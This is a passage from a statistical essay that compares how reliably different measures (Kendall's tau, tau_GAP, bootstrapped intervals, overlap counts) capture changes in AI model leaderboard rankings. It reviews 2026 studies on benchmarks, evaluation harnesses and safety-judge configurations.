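The 0.003% is for the worst possible choice of votes, so it isn't the probability that ordinary noise would change the leader. It shows mainly that the two leaders had almost equal ratings. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that up to 30 random changes to the votes barely moved tau between the old and new rankings. They also found that getting a lower model to overtake a higher one by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped took, on average, about 13 times as many changes as getting it to overtake at all. Tau is a poor guide to how fragile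 the top position is, because swapping the top two of the 64 models in the Chatbot Arena data lowers it by only 0.001.

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*. They analysed about 89,000 decisive votes from the same platform, now called Arena, and describe the top 50 models in its global ranking as statistically indistinguishable. They base this on the platform's website, where only 50 rating points separated first place from 50th, a gap they convert into a 53% chance that the first model beats the 50th.

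Under the paper's formula, which uses powers of ten, a model rated 50 points higher has a 57% chance of winning. The 53% figure comes from using powers of e instead. More importantly, neither number is a significance test. A win rate of 57% over 400 direct votes is 2.8 standard errors from 50%, so enough votes can separate two models that are close in strength. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the top 50 models are close together, and a user who compared answers from the first and the 50th would often prefer the 50th.

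Moondra and colleagues also argue that much of the apparent noise is real disagreement between groups of voters. Grok-4, one of the top five globally, ranked 52nd in votes on prompts in Afro-Asiatic languages. A noise ceiling computed from random halves of the votes would not reveal this disagreement, because both halves have the same mix of languages. However, some groups had as few as 50 votes to rank up to 52 models, so each language ranking needs its own noise ceiling.

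### Ties, score gaps and intervals

One way to handle noise is to treat models that the data can't separate as tied and compute tau-b, which corrects for ties. *A Head-Weighted Gap-Sensitive Correlation Coefficient* (Gao and Oard, 2015) describes an early version by Buckley and Voorhees, who ignored any swap between systems whose scores were within a set margin, such as 5%.

Ties remove accidental reversals, but they can also remove real ones. Suppose neither example board can separate B, C, D, E and F from one another, or G from H. All five discordant pairs are then ties, and tau-b rises from 0.643 to 1. Both boards give the same order for the 17 pairs they can separate, but provide no evidence about the order of the other 11. If board one is precise enough to separate every model and only board two has these ties, tau-b is 0.779, even though the boards don't conflict on any pair that both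 can separate.

The result also depends on the threshold for a tie, as the growth of the SWE-bench tier from 13 models to 29 shows. A ranking with ties can't always represent which models a test can separate, because two models can each be inseparable from a third but separable from each other. For example, if a test can separate only models at least 1.5 points apart, it can't separate a score of 72 from 71, or 71 from 70, but it can separate 72 from 70.

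Gao and Oard prefer to count every swap, with a weight that grows with the difference in scores. Their coefficient, tau_GAP, modifies tau_AP. Where tau_AP uses the share of the models above each rank that the reference board also has ahead, tau_GAP uses their share of the total score gap:

tau_GAP = (2/(n − 1)) × Σ (gaps to correctly placed models above rank i)/(gaps to all models above rank i) − 1

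The sum runs over ranks 2 to n on the evaluated board, and the gaps come from the reference board's scores. Suppose board one's scores are 80 for A, 70, 69, 68, 67 and 66 for B to F, 50 for G and 40 for H. Every pair of models reversed on board two is then at most 3 points apart on board one, and tau_GAP is 0.80, compared with a tau_AP of 0.60.

In a test with 61 search systems, Gao and Oard swapped five random pairs of systems at a time. When the differences within the pairs were statistically significant, tau_GAP averaged 0.65 and tau_AP averaged 0.68. When the differences were not significant, tau_GAP averaged 0.97 and tau_AP averaged 0.92.

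However, tau_GAP does not discount a swap between the top two models when their scores are close, as it was meant to. As in tau_AP, the term for second place is either 0 or 1, whatever the gap in scores. On a leaderboard of eight models, swapping the top two lowers tau_GAP from 1 to 0.714 even if their scores differ by a hundredth of a point.

Bhamidipati and Pal (2009), in *Comparing Scores Intended for Ranking*, use the score gaps between models on both boards. They rescale each board's scores to run from 0 to 1 and imagine adding the same random set of scores to both. The distance for a pair of models is the probability that the two boards would then order it differently. This is h(d₁) + h(d₂) if the original boards disagree about the pair's order and |h(d₁) − h(d₂)| if they agree, where d₁ and d₂ are the pair's rescaled gaps on the two boards and h(d) = d − d²/2.

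A pair of models that is 0.1 apart on both boards but in opposite orders adds 0.19 to the distance. A pair in the same order with gaps of 0.8 and 0.1 adds 0.385, about twice as much. Two boards with identical orderings can therefore be far apart. This makes sense for comparing scores, but the distance no longer measures a change of order. The rescaling also makes the distance depend on the weakest model, because adding a model with a very low score on one board shrinks the gaps between all the other models on that board.

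Both measures treat equal score differences as equivalent everywhere on the scale. Neither accounts for how reliable a gap is. They give a 2-point gap the same weight on 50 questions, where it is probably noise, as on 50,000, where it almost certainly isn't. Gao and Oard acknowledge both limits.

The third response keeps the ordinary distance and adds an interval by bootstrapping, which means resampling the questions, as Jha did for the leaderboards of six models. Each resample must use the same questions for every model, and for both boards if they share their questions. Drawing a separate resample for each model would ignore the tendency of models to miss the same questions. In the eight-model example, this would increase the noise that the bootstrap adds to each gap from about 2 points to nearly 3.

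This method estimates the noise from the data and needs no threshold for ties, but its interval tends to be too low because the original scores already contain noise and resampling adds an equal amount. For two runs of the 500-question benchmark, the resampled tau would average about 0.46, compared with 0.61 between the runs themselves. When the original tau is 1, as in Jha's study, the interval can only extend downwards.

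A partial remedy is to split the questions into halves, resample within each half, and compute an interval for the difference between the noise ceiling and the tau between regimes. The extra noise lowers both values, so much of the bias cancels. Splitting after resampling would not work, because copies of the same question could end up in both halves and raise the ceiling.

The main drawback is that all this needs each model's result on every question, which many leaderboards don't publish. If a leaderboard publishes only the scores and the number of questions, one can still simulate repeats by adding an independent random error to each score. This usually overstates the noise in the gaps between models, which makes the ceiling too low. A tau well below this ceiling is good evidence of a real difference between regimes, but a tau close to it is inconclusive.

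## What the measures have found when AI models are ranked under different regimes

Researchers have compared model rankings after changing the benchmark, the test questions, the software settings, the scoring or the judge. They report coefficients from −0.13 to 0.89, but most of these give little information about what happened to the models a reader would care about most.

### Different benchmarks, with and without fine-tuning

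In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 open models on 24 benchmarks and computed Kendall's tau for each of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks typically put 24% of the model pairs in opposite order. Agreement was only slightly higher between benchmarks of the same kind. Tau averaged 0.54 among the language understanding benchmarks and was 0.55 between the two mathematics tests.

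They attribute much of the disagreement to unequal preparation. Developers train their models on different mixtures of text, some of which contain far more material that resembles a given test. A weaker model can then outrank a stronger one because it was trained on more such material. Each benchmark favours different models, so the rankings differ. Guanhua Zhang (2026), in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, compares this to an exam without shared preparation, in which some students happen to have covered the material in earlier courses.

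The remedy, train-before-test, gives every model the same preparation. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a benchmark's own training questions, which means training it a little further, and then ranked the models on the test questions. Average tau rose to 0.76, or 12% of pairs reversed, and it rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. (The first version of the paper, by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), gives slightly different averages of 0.51 and 0.74.)

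The starkest case was NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that models answer in their own words. Its average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 before fine-tuning to 0.74 after. Qwen1.5-14B ranked 50th before fine-tuning, one place below a version of GPT-2 with 335 million parameters. Afterwards, the Qwen model ranked 14th and the GPT-2 model 57th. Gemma-2-9B ranked first both times, and six of the original top ten models stayed in the top ten. The four that joined them had ranked 15th, 17th, 24th and 40th.

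An average tau over 61 models can't show whether benchmarks agree about the leaders. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so many pairs match a large model with a tiny one. Direct testing ranked some of these easy pairs in the wrong order, as with Qwen and GPT-2, and fine-tuning corrected them. Those corrections raise tau without making the benchmarks agree more about which strong model is best. Only tau computed within groups of similar models would show how much of the rise from 0.52 to 0.76 comes from such pairs.

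The best evidence that the shared fine-tuning procedure did not itself create the agreement comes from perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For base models, which have had no instruction tuning, perplexity before any fine-tuning had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, so the ordering was largely there beforehand. For instruction-tuned models the average was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues expected this, because instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting general text, but the evidence is still weaker for the kind of model most people use.

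The choice of benchmarks also had some influence on the results. The study excluded five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning, which probably favours the method. It also excluded one benchmark whose direct ranking correlated negatively with almost all the others, which makes direct testing look better.

Train-before-test ranks models by how well they do after fine-tuning, so it suits someone choosing a model to fine-tune. Someone who will use a model as it comes needs the direct ranking for their kind of task, even if it disagrees with every other benchmark. Train-before-test also requires training questions and access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service, which rules out many recent benchmarks and some commercial models.

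### Public and hidden tasks

Competitions often rank entries on a public leaderboard during the contest and on hidden tasks at the end. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compares the two rankings for a contest in which teams built AI agents for maintaining industrial equipment. Every entry ran on the same model, Llama 3 70B, so the rankings compare the teams' software, not AI models. Teams improved how an agent plans its work in the planning track and how it carries out a plan in the execution track.

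Each track had 11 public tasks and 11 hidden ones, which were mostly variants of the public tasks. For instance, one public task was a question about whether the system supported a forecasting model called TTM, and its hidden counterpart was about a different model.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Spearman's rho between public and hidden scores | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| Different public scores | 8 | 5 |
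| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Largest change of rank | 8 places | 9 places |

(An appendix gives a rho of 0.62 for planning with a p-value of 0.04. That p-value fits the 11 teams that entered both tracks, not all 20.)

Neither value of rho shows how differently some teams did on the public and hidden tasks. Smart Maintenance Crew led on the public execution tasks, solving eight, but solved only five of the hidden ones. Two teams that had solved five public tasks solved seven hidden ones. Smart Maintenance Crew still won the competition because public scores had twice the weight of hidden scores. On the hidden tasks alone, with the official weights for the two tracks, it would have scored 45.5, and BlueCube, which came fourth, would have scored 60.0.

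Thirteen teams and 11 tasks are too few to support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public execution scores carry no signal about hidden performance. Patel's later position paper with El Maghraoui and colleagues, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), treats the −0.13 as only suggestive, with a 95% interval of about −0.64 to 0.45.

The tests may also have been too short to show a real relationship. If a team solves 55% of such tasks on average, its score on 11 independent tasks has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of 21 points. The public leader's 27-point fall is therefore not very surprising, especially since that team had probably been lucky on the public tasks. Matching the hidden tasks to the public ones should reduce this noise somewhat. But without a noise ceiling for 11 tasks, nobody can tell how much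 of the disagreement comes from differences between the hidden and public tasks.

The competition also shows how much the scoring formula alone can change a ranking. One component of the score was meant to have a weight of 10%, but the organisers left it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. Rescaling it would have swapped the first two teams. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of the component's scale and the weights of the two tracks. The resulting rankings had an average tau of 0.61 with the official ranking of 11 teams, and the official winner stayed first in 44% of them. Both figures depend on the range of weights tried, which included giving one track no weight.

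### Judging a leaderboard by how well its order carries over

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes that a leaderboard for agents should reward predictive validity, which it defines as the correlation between ranks on the tasks used for the leaderboard and ranks on new ones. It describes three tests of increasing severity:

- Held-out tasks: split a benchmark at random and compare the rankings from the two parts.
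- Transfer between subjects: rank the agents on all subjects but one, such as chillers and compressors, and test the ranking on the remaining one, such as hydraulic pumps.
- Altered tasks: reword the requests, rename the equipment, shift the dates or add irrelevant details, without changing what an agent has to do.

A correlation describes a whole ranking, so it can't rank individual agents. The paper therefore adds a score for each agent:

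score = α × average result − β × standard deviation of the agent's rank across the new tests − γ × interquartile range of its results on single tasks

It leaves the three weights and the exact form of the score to future work. As it stands, the second term penalises an agent whose rank improves on new tests as much as one whose rank gets worse. The third term gives odd results on pass-or-fail tasks, where the interquartile range is 1 for an agent that passes half of them and 0 for one that passes a fifth.

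The paper also commits in advance to conditions under which its case would count as well supported. Spearman's rho between old and new ranks should be below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests. The top three agents should fall out of the top five in at least 10% of the splits. And the top ten by the new score should have a Jaccard overlap below 0.85 with the top ten by average result. (A fourth condition is that agents with higher averages also have less stable ranks.)

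Setting such conditions beforehand is good practice, and the top-three condition is close to a real decision because it tests whether a shortlist of three would still look sensible on new tasks. However, it doesn't count changes within the top five, and it is unclear whether one or all of the three agents must drop out. The top-ten condition is much weaker than it looks, because replacing a single agent is enough to meet it. Two top tens that share nine agents have a Jaccard overlap of 9/11, or 0.82.

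A more serious problem is that noise alone can satisfy the condition on rho. In the earlier example of eight models one percentage point apart, two runs with 500 questions each have an average rho of 0.75, even though both measure the same thing. A rho below 0.85 on held-out tasks would therefore not be evidence that the ranking fails to transfer. The threshold would have to be based on the noise ceiling for that panel and number of tasks.

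### The same questions under different settings

*There Is No Neutral Harness* kept the models and questions fixed and varied the harness, the software that presents the questions and reads the answers. It tested 12 models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks under 26 harness configurations. In 24 of these, which combined four prompt formats with six orders of the answer options, the models wrote out their choice. In the other two, the harness picked the option to which the model gave the highest length-adjusted probability.

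The study compared the ordering from one common configuration, used as the reference, with the ordering from each of the others. Tau averaged 0.42, so changing the configuration reversed about 19 of the 66 model pairs on average. The lowest value was −0.09, slightly below the average of 0 for unrelated orderings.

Four models came first under at least one configuration. Gemma4-31b won 16 times, by a median of 181.5 questions, and qwen3-14b won eight times, by a median of 98.5. The other two won once each, by one question and by three, which is weaker evidence that the harness determines which model wins. Changing the answer labels from letters to digits alone put qwen3-14b ahead of gemma4-31b in all six option orders. These two models' leads were too large for a few borderline questions to explain the change of winner.

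The two configurations based on probabilities changed the ranking most. Under them gemma4-31b, the reference leader, came ninth and tenth, while mixtral-8x7b rose from 11th place to the top two. Tau alone would be a poor guide to such a change. If mixtral-8x7b had moved from 11th to first and the other models had kept their order, ten pairs would have been discordant and tau would still have been 0.70.

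The paper also argues that neighbouring models are really tied, because they do equally well on the questions that both answer consistently. A question counts as consistent only if each model gets it right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26, which leaves between 72 and 336 questions per pair. For five of the 11 neighbouring pairs, the two models got exactly the same ones right. This is weaker evidence than the changes of winner, because most of these questions are likely to be very easy or very hard for both models and would rarely separate two neighbours.

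All the comparisons use the same reference, so a different reference could give a different average. The average also depends on how many configurations of each kind are in the grid. The models are open ones with 3 to 70 billion parameters and the tasks are multiple choice, so the figure may not apply to the leading commercial models or to other kinds of task.

### Reported rank and estimated general ability

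Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, changed only how answers are turned into a ranking. The Open LLM Leaderboard ranks models by their average score over six benchmarks. Using results for more than 4,000 of these models, they fitted a statistical model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on a general ability, common to all six benchmarks, and a separate ability for each benchmark. The fit also accounted for each AI model's size, post-training type and submitter.

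The ranking by estimated general ability correlated with the reported ranking, with a rho of 0.86 and a tau of 0.66. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% did. Two unrelated orderings of 4,000 models would have 0.4 models in common in their top 1% on average, so the two rankings agree about the very top hardly better than chance. Of the models in the bottom 1%, 64% stayed there.

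Neither coefficient could have shown this, because the top 40 models account for only 780 of the roughly eight million pairs. Even if 39 of them had dropped to around 400th place, tau would have fallen by less than 0.005.

A tau of 0.66 doesn't usually come with this much change among the leaders. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, nearly half of the models in each of the top 1% and bottom 1% would stay in those groups at that tau. More of the bottom 1% stayed than this, and far fewer of the top 1%, so the leaders seem to differ from the other models in some way.

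Hardy and colleagues attribute the change to noise in the leaderboard, such as differences in how contributors train and submit their models. Another likely reason is that the two rankings measure different things. A model can lead the reported ranking because it is exceptionally good at one or two of the six benchmarks, and the general-ability ranking excludes such specific strengths by design. A user who needs one of those strengths would be wrong to dismiss it as noise. Repeating the six benchmarks with new questions would help separate the explanations, because it would remove the effect of luck but keep that of specific skills.

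### Safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks give models harmful requests, and an AI judge usually decides which of their answers are harmful. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) tested how much the ranking depends on the judge's instructions. Six models answered the 400 requests of HarmBench, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same answers with 12 different prompts. All the prompts defined harm the same way, but half asked the judge to assess each claim in an answer separately, and half asked for one overall verdict. Half of the prompts also gave the judge the role of an expert.

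The average tau between prompts was 0.89 (95% interval 0.80 to 0.96), which corresponds to less than one reversed pair out of 15. In the published harm rates, six of the 12 prompts give exactly the same order. Three more differ only by a tie, and the other three swap Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the six models, with a neighbour. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate of harmful answers under every prompt. When Zhang divided the prompts among three judge models, the average tau fell to 0.74.

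The paper describes both ends of the ranking as stable, but its own resampling supports this only for the least safe model. In 51.5% of the resamples, the order of the two safest models, MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1, varied across the 12 prompts. Requiring the same order under every prompt is a demanding test, because a single prompt that nearly ties two models can reverse their order. One prompt gave both of these models a rate of 4.2%.

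A high tau is less reassuring when a decision depends on the rate itself. DeepSeek V3's rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and rewording a prompt without changing its structure or the judge's role could account for up to 20.1 points of such a difference. Two of the prompts rank all six models in the same order, so tau between them is 1. But if a company refused to deploy models with rates above 20%, every model would pass under one of these prompts and three would fail under the other.

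In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the requests in five safety benchmarks from the scoring methods, then paired every set of requests with every scoring method. All five benchmarks draw on AI companies' usage policies. Thirteen open models answered the requests. Three were "abliterated" versions, altered to stop them refusing, and six were other fine-tuned versions, some specialised in finance or medicine.

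The rankings exclude one scoring method because it counted almost every answer as unsafe. Instead of tau, the paper reports how much each model's rank varied across the remaining combinations. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. The six most stable models each had a standard deviation in rank of at most 0.78 places. For the seven models with average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5, the standard deviation was between 1.30 and 2.57 places, and one finance model moved over a range of nine places.

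This measure is useful because it shows where the ranking is unstable, but part of the pattern follows from the set-up. A model at either end of the list can only move in one direction, so its rank tends to vary less than a middle model's, even with the same noise. Including models altered to comply with harmful requests also makes the unsafe end easy to identify. Still, nine places out of 13 is a large range, and someone choosing between ordinary models would mostly be choosing from the unstable part of the list.

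Changing the scoring method moved the measured rate of unsafe answers more than changing the requests did (a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points versus 9.9). This held for eight of the 13 models, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because their sample is small. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate.

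### Which ranks matter

Top-weighted measures give the most weight to differences in the first places. That suits someone who wants the best model, but a regulator may care mainly about the worst ones, and a buyer with a minimum standard cares about the models near that standard, which may be in the middle of the list. The next table compares board one, A B C D E F G H, with three reorderings of the eight example models, each of which has five discordant pairs with board one. The bottom-weighted column uses Vigna's weighted tau with the ranks counted from last place.

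| | A E B F C D G H | B C D E F A G H | A B C D H G E F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Weighted tau, from the top | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Weighted tau, from the bottom | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Same best model | yes | no | yes |
| Best four in common | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Worst two in common | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first and third boards are reliable for choosing the best model, and the first and second for excluding the two worst. The third board looks best when the top ranks are weighted more heavily, but it is useless for excluding the two worst. The first board is the worst of the three for choosing a shortlist of four. An overlap measure works just as well with a cut-off near the bottom of the ranking as with one near the top.

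Safety rankings are easy to misread because researchers number them in both directions. Xinran Zhang ranks the safest model first, while Khan and Hadfield-Menell give rank 1 to the least safe. The same top-weighted formula would emphasise opposite ends of the two lists, so anyone reporting a top-weighted result has to state which end is the top.

The purpose of a ranking also determines which questions should count. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 136,000 votes on 53 models from LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was then called. About 30% of the prompts concerned software, and the models' order varied between topics. More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users choose and weight the topics. Weighting the ranks can't make up for the wrong mix of questions, so it makes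 sense to choose the questions first.

### Which results can be compared

For studies that report tau, the table gives the share of reversed pairs in brackets. The last column shows whether the measure in the third column could have revealed the change in the fourth.

| Study and what changed | Ranked | Agreement | At the end that matters | Visible in the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: benchmark, direct testing | 61 models | average tau 0.52 (24%) | NQ-Open put a 14-billion-parameter model 50th | no |
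| The same, after fine-tuning | 61 models | average tau 0.76 (12%) | six of NQ-Open's first ten were there before | no |
| Patel and colleagues: public or hidden tasks, planning | 20 teams | rho 0.69 | eventual winner solved five of 11 hidden tasks | no |
| The same, execution | 13 teams | rho −0.13 | public leader fell from eight tasks to five | no |
| The same, scoring weights | 11 teams | average tau 0.61 (20%) | winner stayed first in 44% of combinations | no |
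| *There Is No Neutral Harness*: software settings | 12 models | average tau 0.42 (29%) | four different winners | no |
| Hardy and colleagues: reported score or general ability | over 4,000 models | tau 0.66 (17%), rho 0.86 | one of about 40 leaders stayed in the top 1% | no |
| Xinran Zhang: judge's prompt | 6 models | average tau 0.89 (6%) | same least safe model under all 12 prompts | no |
| Khan and Hadfield-Menell: requests and scoring | 13 models | standard deviation of each model's rank | middle ranks unstable, ends mostly stable | yes |

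The safest comparison in the table is between 0.52 and 0.76, because the models and benchmarks are the same and only the fine-tuning differs. Xinran Zhang's 0.89 and 0.74 both come from the same answers by the same six models, but the judge and the prompt wording both changed, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the judge alone. The two tracks of the competition are harder to compare because they had different numbers of teams and the execution scores took only five values.

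The averages of 0.42 for software settings and 0.52 for benchmarks don't show that software settings disturb a ranking more than a change of benchmark does. The 61 models include some that are 200 times as large as others, which makes many pairs easy to order, while the 12 models are closer in size. The benchmark average also covers all pairs of benchmarks, while the settings average covers only comparisons with a single reference. For similar reasons, 0.89 on six models doesn't show that safety rankings are more robust than ability rankings. Jha's crowd workers and experts also ranked six models, and their rankings were identical (a tau of 1.00), but the gaps between those models were different.

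Spearman's rho has to be converted before it can be compared with Kendall's tau, because the two can differ widely on the same data. Hardy and colleagues' two rankings have a rho of 0.86 but a tau of 0.66. Under the normal approximation, the planning track's rho of 0.69 corresponds to a tau of about 0.50, which is no higher than the agreement between benchmarks under direct testing. The approximation is rough here because so many teams were tied. A standard deviation of ranks can't be converted to tau this way, and it tends to grow with the number of models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell's values can be compared with one another but not with anything else in the table.

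None of the headline figures comes with a noise ceiling either, and a low value is much more likely to be noise with 11 tasks than with 3,679.

Testing whether settings or benchmarks affect rankings more requires varying both for the same models. The published records of *There Is No Neutral Harness* contain every answer its 12 models gave on four benchmarks under 26 configurations, so anyone can compute tau between benchmarks under one configuration, tau between configurations on one benchmark, and a noise ceiling for each.
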